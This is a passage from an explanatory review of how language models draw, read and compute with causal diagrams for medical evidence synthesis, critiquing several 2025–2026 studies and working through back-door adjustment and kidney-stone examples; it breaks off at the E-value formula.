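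Even with the full list, models tend to draw too many arrows. *InsightFlow* (2026) compared causal graphs that a model and two people drew of 46 mental-health sessions. The model's graphs resembled each person's about as much as the two people's graphs resembled each other. But the model's graphs had an average of 1.06 triangles (three variables that are all connected), compared with 0.40 and 0.14 in the human graphs. Adding a direct arrow alongside a chain that already explains the effect can produce a triangle.

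GPT-5.2 shows the same tendency in *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues, 2026). The task was to draw causal arrows between 13 variables, such as age, smoking and preterm birth. On a single attempt, GPT-5.2 found nearly all of the 31 arrows in an expert's diagram, but about half of the arrows it drew were not in that diagram. Komarasamy and colleagues then added a feedback loop in which GPT-5.2 proposed several diagrams, a program scored how well each fitted data from 3,856 women, and the best ones went into the next prompt. The final diagram had all 31 of the expert's arrows and 30 that the expert had not drawn.

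Finding all 31 of the expert's arrows is less impressive given that the final diagram connected 61 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 variables. A diagram that connected every pair in the right direction would also contain all 31, and 40% of its arrows would match the expert's, compared with 51% in the final diagram.

Komarasamy and colleagues' main measure, structural intervention distance, takes the expert's diagram as correct and counts the cause-and-effect pairs for which another diagram would lead to the wrong adjustment. Their method scored 0, the best possible result. But any diagram without cycles scores 0 if it contains all the expert's arrows, however many it adds. It is reasonable to treat extra arrows more leniently, because they mostly lead to unnecessary adjustments, while a missing arrow can hide a confounder. Unnecessary adjustments still require more data and can make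 estimates less precise.

Many of the extra arrows may be correct. A clinician rated 26 of the 30 as established and the other four as plausible. However, the clinician saw a statistic from the data for each arrow, and the list apparently included no deliberately false ones, so the ratings don't show whether the clinician would have rejected a false arrow. Some of the accepted arrows may also be indirect effects. Komarasamy and colleagues attribute several to mediators missing from the data. But gestational diabetes and preeclampsia, the mediators they mention between a mother's age and preterm birth, are both among the 13 variables.

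Requiring several models to agree can produce the opposite error, missing connections that experts include. *Enhancing Causal Discovery in Chronic Diseases* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, September 2025) presented a system called MAGIC, which combines votes from several language models with survey data and clinical information. Of the pairs MAGIC connected, 94.1% were also connected in a diagram that experts had agreed on, but it found only 64.0% of the experts' connections. When the direction of each connection also had to match, the figures were 73.5% and 50.0%.

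These percentages fit an expert diagram with 50 arrows. MAGIC would then have drawn 34, of which 25 were correct, seven pointed the wrong way and two connected the wrong pairs. It would have missed another 18 connections entirely. The resulting 27 errors match the total that Kim, Jang and colleagues report. An analyst who used MAGIC's diagram would rarely see a connection that the experts rejected, but could easily overlook a confounder.

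For now, a model's diagram is most useful as a draft for someone to correct. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a hospital project in which GPT-5-mini draws a separate diagram for each patient, and the researchers check it on a screen that also shows the model's reasoning and the patient's timeline. Adding a few deliberately false arrows to such drafts would show how carefully people check them.

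## Whether showing a model a causal graph improves its judgement

The simplest way to use a causal graph is to put it in the model's prompt. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (2026) explains that a graph-based retrieval program selects the entities, links or paths relevant to a question, converts them to text and adds that text to the prompt.

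Showing a model a causal graph could improve its answer for several reasons. The graph may contain a fact the model lacked, such as that severe dementia keeps people from exercising. Its layout may help the model keep track of facts it already had. Or the graph may only add relevant text to the prompt, in which case a few extra paragraphs would work just as well.

### What a fair test needs

In the memory clinic's records, exercisers kept a stable memory more often than other patients. To test whether a causal diagram helps a model judge these records, a review team should ask the same model the same question with the same documents, once with the diagram and once without it. If the model can search more papers when it has the diagram, those papers may account for any improvement. A third test, with the diagram's content written in ordinary sentences, would show whether the graph format adds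 anything beyond the information it contains.

To test whether a causal graph improves a model's judgement, the questions have to require causal judgement. A graph won't help a model find out how many patients exercised, because the model can read that in the records. A better question is whether the records show that an exercise class would slow memory loss, because the answer depends on how the severity of dementia influences both exercise and memory.

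The correct answers used to score the model also have to come from a source other than the diagram. If the diagram contains severity → exercise and severity → memory, a model asked which variable is a confounder can copy the answer. It would also be marked correct for copying a mistake. Specialists who have not seen the diagram could write the answers, or the questions could cover treatments whose effects a later trial has established.

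### The dementia exercise system

Ngo and Rahgozar's January 2026 agent answers questions about 234 abstracts on exercise for people with dementia. It runs on GPT-5-mini and searches with LightRAG, a program that builds a knowledge graph from documents. LightRAG uses a language model to identify entities (such as treatments, outcomes and mechanisms) and the relationships between them. It then merges duplicates and stores a short summary of each one under keywords.

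The agent handles a question in four steps:

1. LightRAG looks up specific keywords, such as the name of a memory test, and broader themes. It returns the matching entries and their immediate neighbours in the graph.
2. The agent sorts the evidence by population, intervention, comparison, outcome and study design.
3. For a complex question, the agent works through a set list of tasks, which includes looking for causal paths, mediators and confounders.
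4. The agent draws a causal diagram and writes an answer with citations and limitations.

For a question about aerobic exercise and memory, the diagram has one path through fitness and brain blood flow, and another through BDNF and the size of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The agent draws this diagram from abstracts it has already retrieved, so the evaluation mostly tests the effect of having a model draw a diagram, not giving it one. Every link needs support from a retrieved abstract. This stops the agent from inventing links, but an abstract that reports only a correlation between BDNF and memory could still count as support.

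Human assessors marked ten answers from each system, giving each answer a score out of ten. GPT-5-mini without the abstracts scored 34 out of 100 in total, LightRAG without the causal agent scored 94, and the causal agent scored 95.

The gap between 34 and 95 is very weak evidence about the effect of causal graphs. One question is about the sample size "in the 36-week study", and another requires a comparison of the "first three studies". A model that has not been given the collection cannot identify these studies, and GPT-5-mini scored zero on half of the questions. Ngo and Rahgozar attribute the gap to having the documents, although they also credit explicit causal reasoning in their conclusion.

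Comparing the agent with LightRAG is fairer, because both search the same graph. The agent's one-mark lead seems to come from the two questions that required combining evidence from several studies. Both systems got full marks on the six simplest questions, so those questions could not reveal any benefit from a diagram. The agent's answers were about twice as long, at 1,600 to 1,800 words. Ngo and Rahgozar recommend LightRAG for routine questions.

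The abstract also reports "zero hallucinations" for the agent, compared with 10% (one of ten answers) for the model without documents. LightRAG had none either, so the difference can't be attributed to the diagram. With only ten answers, the agent's true rate could be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

Only the question about the optimal duration of exercise clearly needs causal judgement. Even for that question, the assessors marked how correct and complete the answers were relative to the abstracts, and did not separately mark whether causal claims stayed within the evidence.

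Each system answered each question only once. Ngo and Rahgozar also set out to learn whether clinicians and researchers find the diagrams more trustworthy and useful than text, but they report no study with clinicians. Diagrams may help most when clinicians check an answer, since a specialist could spot a wrong arrow more quickly than a wrong sentence in a 1,700-word answer.

### Four versions of the same cardiovascular scenario

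*Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, August 2026) came closer to meeting the first requirement. In this pilot, GPT-5.4 answered the same treatment questions with different graph text in the prompt. The graph has 117 entities and 257 numbered statements, such as that ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure. A program used the graph to generate 80 scenarios, ten in each of eight categories, including confounded associations and uncertain evidence.

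In one scenario, an adult has persistent high blood pressure, and the options are lisinopril, atenolol and stopping smoking. The model has to choose one and give the numbers of the statements that explain how it works. It does this in four conditions:

- **No graph:** only the scenario and the options.
- **Knowledge graph:** what each option is used for, its side effects and the evidence, but not the steps by which it works.
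- **Causal paths:** the steps from the drug to the outcome. Lisinopril acts on an enzyme in a hormone system that raises blood pressure, which lowers blood pressure and so prevents heart attacks and strokes.
- **Both:** the causal paths together with the evidence and safety information.

| | No graph | Knowledge graph | Causal paths | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment | 0.948 | 0.873 | 0.808 | 0.886 |
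| Match with the expected causal path (F1) | – | 0.579 | 0.808 | 0.838 |
| Unsupported claims | – | 0.259 | 0.192 | 0.114 |
| Answers scored | 77 | 79 | 78 | 79 |

Counting the errors changes both the initial impression that the graphs made the model worse at choosing a treatment and the impression that they made it better at justifying its choice. Mumtaz and colleagues do not list the error counts, so the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

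| Wrong treatments (calculated) | No graph | Knowledge graph | Causal paths | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 4 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Uncertain evidence | Unknown | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Multiple pathways | Unknown | 0 or 1 | 6 | 0 |

With any kind of graph, the model never chose the expected treatment when the evidence was uncertain. The published overall scores imply nine scored answers in this category per condition, so the model made nine such errors in each condition with a graph. Excluding this category, it chose correctly in 70 of 70 scenarios with both graphs, 69 of 70 with the knowledge graph and 63 of 69 with causal paths. Without a graph, the figure is between 63 and 67 out of 67.

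In those nine answers, the model got full marks for recognising that the evidence was insufficient, but it seems to have lost the treatment mark because it then declined to choose. Without a graph, it also recognised the uncertainty every time, yet it chose the expected treatment in at least six of ten cases. The graphs may therefore have made the model less likely to choose a treatment when the evidence was weak. A reviewer might welcome that, but it counts as failure in the main accuracy score. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave open whether declining to choose should count as correct.

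This cannot explain the six errors on multiple pathways. In these scenarios, the model did badly with causal paths alone and made no errors when it also had the evidence and safety information. Perhaps a list of mechanisms is a poor guide when several treatments work by different routes, because it does not show which treatment the guidelines prefer. Ten scenarios with one answer each are too few to tell whether this is the reason.

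Justifications scored better with a graph mostly because of how they were graded. In the lisinopril scenario, the causal-path prompt contained exactly the four statement numbers that the answer key required, so the model could copy them. Without a graph, the model had no numbers to copy, so it scored zero for recall regardless of what it knew about the drug.

"Unsupported" means that a claim is missing from the graph text in the prompt, not that it is false. The knowledge-graph prompt left out how lisinopril works, so a correct explanation from the model's own knowledge could count as unsupported. In the other two graph conditions, the rate of unsupported claims equals the rate of wrong treatments (15 out of 78 with causal paths and 9 out of 79 with both). The two measures may count the same answers. If so, the fall from 0.192 to 0.114 reflects the same six multiple-pathway errors and is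 not separate evidence that the model invented less.

The scenarios on confounded associations come closest to what a reviewer needs, but they were too easy. The model made no errors on them when given causal paths or both graphs, and at most one when given the knowledge graph. All the expected answers come from the graph, so even a harder set would mainly have tested how well the model reads it. Mumtaz and colleagues present the pilot as a demonstration of their scoring method and do not claim that any of the four conditions is best.

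### Using the graph to choose what the model reads

Other systems use a graph earlier, to select which material reaches the model. In *CC-RAG* (Parekh, Jiang and Han, 2025), GPT-4o extracted 419 cause-and-effect statements from 20 documents about Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder. CC-RAG finds the statements closest to a question and follows their links forward to effects or backward to causes. A language model then picks the best of the resulting chains and writes an answer from it.

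Three people compared CC-RAG's answers to 25 questions with those from ordinary retrieval and from GPT-4o alone. A majority preferred CC-RAG's answers on 13 questions, ordinary retrieval's on six and GPT-4o's on two, and the reviewers were split on four. A result at least as uneven as 13 to 6 would occur about one time in six if reviewers had no preference between CC-RAG and ordinary retrieval. CC-RAG's lead was clearer, at 15 to 4, when the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. But the reviewers judged accuracy, clarity and brevity together, so their votes do not show which answers were correct.

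CC-RAG also scored 0.88 for similarity to causal chains written by people, compared with 0.77 for ordinary retrieval, but an answer written as a chain has an obvious advantage on this measure.

One of Parekh and colleagues' own examples shows how a chain can mislead. The text is about fulminant type 1 diabetes, in which the cells that make insulin die very quickly. The question is how susceptibility genes ultimately affect the timely treatment of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. Working from links that human annotators had extracted, a model replied that it did not have enough information. CC-RAG found a chain:

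genes trigger the disease → the disease necessitates diagnosis → early diagnosis is critical for timely treatment.

The model concluded that the genes affect timely treatment. Parekh and colleagues count this as a success, but the refusal was the better answer because the chain only appears to support the conclusion. Its last two links describe what doctors need to do, and a gene that causes diabetes does not make anyone's treatment earlier or later.

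*CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system in which a program finds the three graph entries closest to the question and follows their links for up to three steps. GPT-4o mini then identifies which of the resulting paths are causal, summarises them and answers from the summary. CausalRAG scored 78.0 out of 100 for faithfulness to the documents, compared with 67.4 for HippoRAG2, a graph-based system with no causal step.

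Wang and colleagues did not test CausalRAG without the causal step, so the wider search may explain much of the gain. Their average score rose from 0.53 to 0.82 as they increased the numbers of starting entries and steps from one to five. A language model wrote the questions, which concerned academic papers in many fields but only about 21,000 tokens of text (roughly 16,000 words). The scores measure whether the system found relevant passages and stayed close to them, not whether its causal conclusions were sound.

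The paper also uses "causal" loosely. It gives diapers and beer as an example of two things that may be causally connected although their meanings are unrelated. In the well-known story, the two products sell together, but a common cause, such as a baby at home, is a more likely explanation than one purchase causing the other.

Newer work covers larger collections of documents. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *CausalRAG2* that earlier causal methods were mostly limited to single documents or local contexts. They report that their new version outperforms other graph-based systems on several datasets.

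### When the model reads the graph without the text

*Structure Over Scale* (Saouda, Bale and colleagues, July 2026) tested graph-based selection more directly. The system first defines a fixed list of medical variables, such as how well a treatment works for a given cancer. It then builds a graph of causal links between them and attaches supporting passages to each link. When a question arrives, a program follows the links and collects the passages. GPT-5.4-mini receives the passages but normally does not see the graph.

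They compared this with other ways of answering 2,062 medical questions. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| What GPT-5.4-mini received | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages chosen through the causal graph | 0.668 |
| Passages chosen by similarity to the question | 0.608 |
| The whole collection of documents | 0.505 |
| Names and links from the causal graph, without passages | 0.480 |

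The graph helped find text but was a poor substitute for it. Saouda and colleagues conclude that the graph works as a filter and that the model relies on the retrieved text instead of the graph's structure. Their first conclusion is well supported, although some of the gain may come from giving the model more text, since ordinary retrieval supplied five passages while the graph method could collect passages from many links.

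The test does not establish the second part. Removing the passages takes away facts as well as wording, so a low score was likely even if the graph would have helped a model that also had the text. Testing the passages and the graph together would have settled this, but the study did not include that condition.

The results are also little evidence that the links need to be causal. LightRAG, which uses an ordinary knowledge graph, scored 0.673 on the same questions, and Fast GraphRAG, which is also non-causal, scored 0.690. More than half of the questions only asked for a fact, so causal links may not have helped much.

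A second, more demanding set had 375 questions about epilepsy, 80% of which required several steps of reasoning, according to Saouda and colleagues. A language model wrote the questions and answers from two textbooks, and two neurologists corrected them, so the answers did not come from the graph. Causal-graph selection scored between 0.604 and 0.611, compared with 0.397 for ordinary retrieval. But Microsoft's GraphRAG, which groups related entities and summarises each group, scored 0.606 without a causal graph. Organising the material helped a great deal, but using a causal graph to do it gave no advantage over GraphRAG.

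LightRAG, which scored 94% on the dementia abstracts, scored 0.334 on the epilepsy questions, below ordinary retrieval. A high score on one small collection therefore does not reliably predict how a graph-based system will do on another.

### An agent that weighs evidence for a diagnosis

*MedEinst* is a diagnostic benchmark of 5,383 patient pairs, each with an original patient and an edited version whose altered history changes the correct answer. It also includes an agent that builds a graph for each patient.

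The agent uses the open model Qwen3-32B. It lists likely diagnoses, records the patient's symptoms separately, and links the two in a graph. It then searches PubMed and another database for evidence that would separate the diagnoses, and checks which expected findings are missing. Each diagnosis gets a score of the form

score = *w*₁ × matches − *w*₂ × conflicts − *w*₃ × missing findings,

where the weights *w* are fixed in advance. The model makes its final choice with the graph, the scores and similar past cases in front of it.

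The paper equates these stages with Pearl's three rungs and treats the search for more evidence as an intervention. But a search changes only what the doctor knows, so it is not an intervention in Pearl's sense, which would change something in the patient. The agent's links record whether a finding supports a diagnosis, conflicts with it or rules it out. These links are a sensible way to organise a diagnosis, but they do not form a causal diagram and would not show a reviewer which variables to adjust for.

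The researchers added the agent's parts in two stages. The last column below is a calculation from their figures.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | First patient correct | Both patients correct | Second correct, when the first was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 29% |
| With the graph and outside search | 55.5% | 19.9% | 36% |
| With past cases and refined disease graphs as well | 69.5% | 24.2% | 35% |

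The combined system clearly helped. It also beat GPT-5 alone, which got both patients right in 15.8% of pairs. But the first stage introduced the graph together with outside search and a structured procedure, so the graph's own contribution is unknown. Giving Qwen3-32B the same search results as plain text would help separate the graph's effect from the rest.

The second stage drew on past cases from the same dataset's training set, and GPT-5 corrected the agent whenever it missed the known diagnosis. This raised accuracy on the first patient by 14 points, but when the agent got the first patient right, it was no more likely than before to get the second right. It repeated the first patient's diagnosis less often but chose another wrong diagnosis more often.

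### Training a model to draw the graph first

A model can also produce its own graph before it answers. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, trained four small models to do this on questions from CLadder. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a description of the causal diagram and a worked solution for each question, and the researchers checked its final answers against the known ones. They kept 6,357 examples and expanded them to 25,368, mainly by reordering the listed variables and arrows.

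For comparison, they trained the same models on the questions and answers alone.

| Test and model | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained on diagram, solution and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| CLadder, Mistral 7B | 59.6% | 67.6% | 92.8% |
| CLadder, Baichuan2 7B | 52.3% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| WIQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 49.1% | 55.7% |
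| HaluEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 45.0% | 54.9% |

WIQA consists of questions about how a change would affect a process described in a short text. HaluEval consists of answers and summaries that may contain invented information. Training on answers alone made Llama worse on both, while training with diagrams made it slightly better. Even after training with diagrams, its HaluEval score was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

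Li and colleagues attribute the gains to structured causal reasoning. Their comparison is evidence of some benefit from the worked material, but it removes the diagram and the solution together, so it cannot separate their effects. A small model may learn a great deal from step-by-step arithmetic even without a diagram. Training on the solution alone would have tested that.

The CLadder scores need particular caution because training on CLadder items may teach a model the surface patterns that Clarke and colleagues found. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by using different stories and graphs for training and testing, but patterns from the question generator could still carry over.

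### Writing a graph down and then reading it

*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment, though a non-medical one. It used Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which each problem pairs a list of which invented variables correlate with a causal claim about them. The claim counts as true only if it holds in every causal diagram that fits the list.

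A three-variable example shows why this is difficult. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. Under the benchmark's assumptions, C must be a common effect of A and B. Now suppose A and B also correlate with each other, but not among cases with the same value of C. Then A → C → B, B → C → A and A ← C → B all fit, so "A causes C" does not follow. With six variables, a model has to keep track of many such possibilities.

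Sun and colleagues had the model work in two turns. In the first, it filled in a fixed form listing the connected pairs, the unconnected pairs, the colliders and the arrows whose direction was certain. In the second, it received this list and checked the claim against it. No outside program worked out the answer. The comparison version got detailed instructions for the same method but answered in one turn.

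With Qwen3.5-27B, the two-turn method raised the average F1 score for "yes" answers from 77.5 to 86.5 over three runs. Two further checks make the graph itself a likely cause. In the first, the model wrote its first-turn analysis as ordinary prose. It scored 67.6, below the 73.0 for the one-turn version in the same set of experiments, while the graph version scored 86.4, so an extra turn alone was evidently not enough. In the second, the slightly newer Qwen3.6-27B received instructions that used graph vocabulary but did not require it to write a graph, and its score barely changed.

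This is much closer to a fair test, because the model and the premises stay the same, the questions require causal deduction, and the correct answers do not depend on the graph the model writes. Models that already did well benefited less. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 85.4 to 88.6 in a single run, so a stronger model might gain very little on problems of this size.

Corr2Cause also differs from evidence synthesis because it supplies every correlation and independence as a fact, with no sampling error, missing variables or badly run studies. A reviewer has to decide which reported relationships to believe before anyone can draw the graph.

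Errors in the graph would matter because the model tends to follow it. Sun and colleagues hid the premises from Qwen3.5-27B and replaced its graph with a different valid one that reversed the correct answer. The model switched to the new answer 90% of the time. Because it had only the graph to work from, this does not show what it would do if the graph contradicted a paper in the same prompt. When the researchers replaced the model's own graphs with correct ones, most of the remaining errors disappeared. The model could usually read a correct graph, and its main difficulty was producing one.

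## Calculating with a causal diagram instead of reading it

Once someone has drawn a causal diagram, working out what to adjust for is mechanical, and so is the arithmetic that follows. A review team can therefore use a language model to turn the reviewer's question into a treatment, an outcome and a proposed diagram. A program can then check whether the diagram and the available data are enough to determine the effect (identification) and find a set of variables to adjust for. Statistical code then estimates the effect.

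There is good reason not to have a language model estimate effect sizes itself. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave four models correct causal diagrams but no data, and asked for the size of each effect. The three larger models, including GPT-5.4, gave different answers on repeated runs, even at the setting meant to keep answers the same. The researchers then tested a false arrow in four different places in one diagram. The other three models' estimates became less accurate each time, as one would expect. GPT-5.4's estimates became more accurate on one of the two main measures, which is hard to explain if it was using the diagram properly. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using models this way for real clinical decisions.

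### The back-door test as an algorithm

Take the earlier diagram for exercise and memory in dementia, which has five variables and these arrows:

- severity → exercise
- severity → memory
- exercise → BDNF → memory
- exercise → admission ← memory

Admission to a nursing home is the collider. The program receives the diagram, the treatment (exercise), the outcome (memory) and a proposed adjustment set. It then takes three steps:

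1. Reject the set if it contains anything that exercise affects. Following the arrows forward from exercise leads to BDNF, memory and admission, so only severity is allowed.
2. Delete every arrow that leaves exercise. Any remaining connection between exercise and memory cannot be an effect of exercise.
3. Look for an open path between exercise and memory. Adjusting for a variable on a path closes the path, unless the variable is a collider. A path through a collider is closed already, and adjusting for the collider, or for something it affects, can open it.

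| Proposed set | Step 1 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | exercise ← severity → memory is open | Reject |
| Severity | Pass | No open path | Accept |
| Severity and BDNF | Fail | No open path | Reject |
| Severity and admission | Fail | No open path | Reject |

Without step 1, the program would accept every set that contains severity, including the one with the collider. A reviewer can also apply the test to a published cohort study, without patient data, by entering the variables its researchers adjusted for.

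If the clinic never recorded severity, no adjustment set passes. The effect may still be identifiable by another route. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) explains that a complete procedure called the ID algorithm can decide whether it is, for any diagram. In this diagram, the analyst can use front-door adjustment, which estimates how much exercise changes BDNF, then how much BDNF changes memory among people who exercise equally, and combines the two. This works only because the diagram has no direct arrow from exercise to memory. If exercise also helps memory through better blood flow, that arrow belongs in the diagram, and the effect is no longer identifiable, however many patients the clinic has.

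### Does calculation improve the answers?

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that tests whether running code helps models reason about causes. It has 75 questions and 75 simulated data sets built around traps such as confounding, adjusting for a collider, and applying a result to a different population. Ten models answered both directly from the raw data and after writing and running analysis code. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks were close to those of three human graders trained in statistics.

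| Share of available marks, direct → with code | Confounding | Mediation | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% → 62% | 58% → 50% | 41% → 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% → 47% | 53% → 49% | 25% → 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% → 33% | 41% → 42% | 26% → 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% → 5% | 19% → 11% | 14% → 8% |

In Du and colleagues' full results, using code raised average scores across the ten models from 21% to 29% on confounding and from 17% to 30% on applying results to other populations, but lowered them on mediation, interventions and counterfactuals. A caption in the paper nevertheless says that code brought substantial gains on every task. Weak models often wrote code that failed, and one chance to fix it brought their scores back to about what they were when the models answered without code.

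A model that can run code still needs to know what to adjust for. The easiest version of the benchmark's Simpson's paradox question names the confounder, while the hardest gives no hints. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 with code scored 58% on the easiest questions and 20% on the hardest. No model received a causal diagram, so the benchmark measures only the value of calculation without one.

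In one reported failure, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged a drink beneficial when it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was named "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. A regression gives the same result under either name, which is a strong argument for calculating the effect instead of relying on a model's judgment.

The accuracy of a model's estimates also depends on whether it runs tested code or writes its own. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, used by Netflix, in which people still choose the confounders. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten simulated data sets, keeping the analysis plan fixed and varying only the model's tools. The model's estimates were most accurate when it ran a tested statistical notebook and less accurate when it wrote its own code. Without any code,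 its answers were unrelated to the true effects.

A harder test used data from a real job-training experiment but replaced its control group with people from one of two general surveys. Only the notebook gave reasonable estimates, with median errors of 19% for one survey and 52% for the other. With the second survey, the trained people had so little in common with the comparison group that the system withheld approval in all but one run. A review team would want such a warning before relying on an estimate.

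### Checking a proposed adjustment set

A program can also check a model's proposals instead of finding the adjustment set itself. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) had small open models from 2024 answer each question eight times. A program then scored every answer, partly with a version of the back-door test, and chose the first one with the top score. When the question came with a diagram, the chosen answer was correct 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for choosing the most common answer or having another model choose.

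Voting does badly because several different sets can be valid. If 60% of the answers are valid but divide evenly among four sets, each set gets 15% of the votes, and a single wrong answer with the other 40% wins.

Still, 42.1% is a poor score on questions that a graph algorithm can answer exactly once it has the diagram. Vaidya and colleagues recommend extracting a single diagram and computing the answer directly from it whenever the extraction is reliable. When a text stated the causal links or mechanisms clearly, this approach was right 93–97% of the time, against 82–84% for checking separate answers. When the text was a narrative full of distractions, the two did about equally well (84% and 86%).

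Those figures cover only the 153 of 240 cases in which the solver could run. Across all 240, the models recovered the exact diagram 39% of the time from plain statements and 6% of the time from narratives. An inexact diagram can still give the right answer if the mistakes are in irrelevant arrows, but one missing arrow from a confounder can reverse the answer even when nearly all the others are right.

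The program's ordinary check, as Vaidya and colleagues describe it, applies step 3 of the back-door test but not step 1, so it would accept severity and admission together in the dementia example. A stricter version also applies step 1.

Newer models do better at identification, at least in invented settings. Leban and colleagues' benchmark gives an agent a story that implies a causal diagram, a data set and a sandbox for running code. Established software determines whether the effect is identifiable, and the correct response is to abstain when it isn't. GPT-6 Astra got 96.1% of the tasks with a right or wrong answer, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with 81%. Each run had only about 34 such tasks, so small differences mean little. The stories also describe unmeasured confounders, which may be missing from a published study.

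Real studies leave more for the model to work out. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions from textbooks and published research, mostly in political science. The model chose the right type of study design 81% of the time but got every detail right only 38% of the time. The 38% reflects a strict standard, because many of the errors were in the label for the type of effect. Its lists of control variables, a more useful measure for adjustment, were acceptable 71% of the time. Of the 51 faulty lists, 42 left out a variable that the analysis needed.

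### Two attempts with COVID-19 data

In *Leveraging Generative AI for Interpretable Clinical Decision Making Through Causal Graphs*, Ahsen, Kittani and colleagues studied how steroids affect deaths within 28 days, using the records of 2,074 hospital patients with COVID-19. Four models and three human teams drew causal diagrams, a program checked the diagrams for open back-door paths, and standard software estimated the effects. The researchers then compared the results with RECOVERY, a large randomised trial.

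OpenAI's o3 drew the most successful diagram. Across 1,500 random resamples of the patients, 62.4% of its estimates fell within the trial's confidence intervals, but a diagram that adjusted only for age reached 59.7%. For the sickest patients, whom steroids helped most in the trial, none of the diagrams produced estimates within those intervals. Too few patients or unmeasured confounding may explain that failure, and a better algorithm wouldn't fix either problem.

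Models that had to estimate the effect without a diagram did much worse in the two less severe groups, with 1% to 37% of estimates inside the trial's intervals. However, they apparently wrote their own analysis code, which mishandled the timing of treatment, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the diagram from that of the tested software. Three of the researchers also work for the company that makes the diagram platform.

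Alemi, Lybarger and colleagues (2025), in *Causal networks guiding large language models*, trained a language model to imitate a calculation. They already had a network of regression equations that predicts a COVID-19 test result from age, sex and symptoms. They used it to generate pairs of patient descriptions and probabilities, and trained the model on those pairs.

With questionnaire answers from 822 patients, the network had an AUROC of 0.91 and the language model 0.88. With free-text descriptions from 80 people, the network had 0.75 and the language model 0.76. The free-text descriptions left out 82% of the information the network uses, compared with 13% for the questionnaire answers. Alemi and colleagues suggest that the model should ask about the missing symptoms. It could also pass the answers to the original network, which would avoid the small loss in performance from imitating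 it.

This study provides little evidence about treatment effects because its network predicts a diagnosis. The arrows run from symptoms, such as loss of smell, to the test result, although the infection causes the symptoms. A program that treated these arrows as causal would predict that restoring someone's sense of smell could change whether they have COVID-19.

### What a solver cannot repair

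A program calculates as if the diagram were correct. Suppose a model drew the kidney stone diagram with the arrow from stone size to treatment reversed. Stone size would then count as an effect of treatment, so step 1 would exclude it. No arrow would lead into treatment, so there would be no back-door path to close, and the program would report the unadjusted rates.

| Arrow in the diagram | Adjust for | Success with surgery | Success with percutaneous removal |
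|---|---|---|---|
| Stone size → treatment | Stone size | 83.3% | 77.9% |
| Treatment → stone size | Nothing | 78.0% | 82.6% |

The result for the same 700 patients now favours the other procedure, although the program calculated correctly both times. The error in the diagram cannot be detected from the data, because both diagrams connect every pair of variables and so neither implies an independence to test against the counts.

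No surgeon would draw the second diagram, but a model given only a column headed "stone size" might treat it as a measurement made after the procedure. A rule that treatment cannot affect anything measured before it would catch this error if the data include the order of events.

A missing variable is harder to catch. If frailty influenced the surgeons' choice but was not in the diagram, the program would still report that adjusting for stone size alone is enough. In the earlier tests of model-drawn diagrams, models left out confounders that experts included.

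### Several diagrams, E-values and expert review

The simplest precaution is to run the analysis under every plausible diagram and report all the results. In the kidney stone example, surgery would be 5.4 points ahead under one diagram and 4.6 points behind under the other. Reporting both would show readers that the conclusion depends on a single arrow.

*CAUSALGUARD* (2026) describes a way to combine the candidates. A language model gives each possible arrow a probability, and a program uses these probabilities to generate many diagrams. The program removes arrows the data do not support and gives more weight to diagrams that fit well. It then averages the effect estimates from the diagrams and uses held-out data to set the width of a 90% interval. On the two benchmark data sets with known effects, the intervals contained the true effect 99.9% and 97.1% of the time. On the other three data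 sets, the researchers could check only whether the intervals contained the method's own weighted target.

Another test of CausalGuard added a collider to one data set. Coverage fell to 82.3% for an analysis that adjusted for the collider, while CausalGuard's stayed at 99.9%. But CausalGuard excluded the collider because it was labeled as coming after treatment, so the test does not show that the method can detect a collider from data.

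Averaging would not help the kidney stone analysis. Both diagrams fit the counts equally well, so the weights would depend on the model's initial probabilities. With equal weights, the average puts surgery 0.4 points ahead, a result neither diagram supports. The method also assumes there are no hidden confounders.

Sensitivity analysis deals with that last problem by asking how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. VanderWeele and Ding proposed the E-value for this purpose in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

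E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

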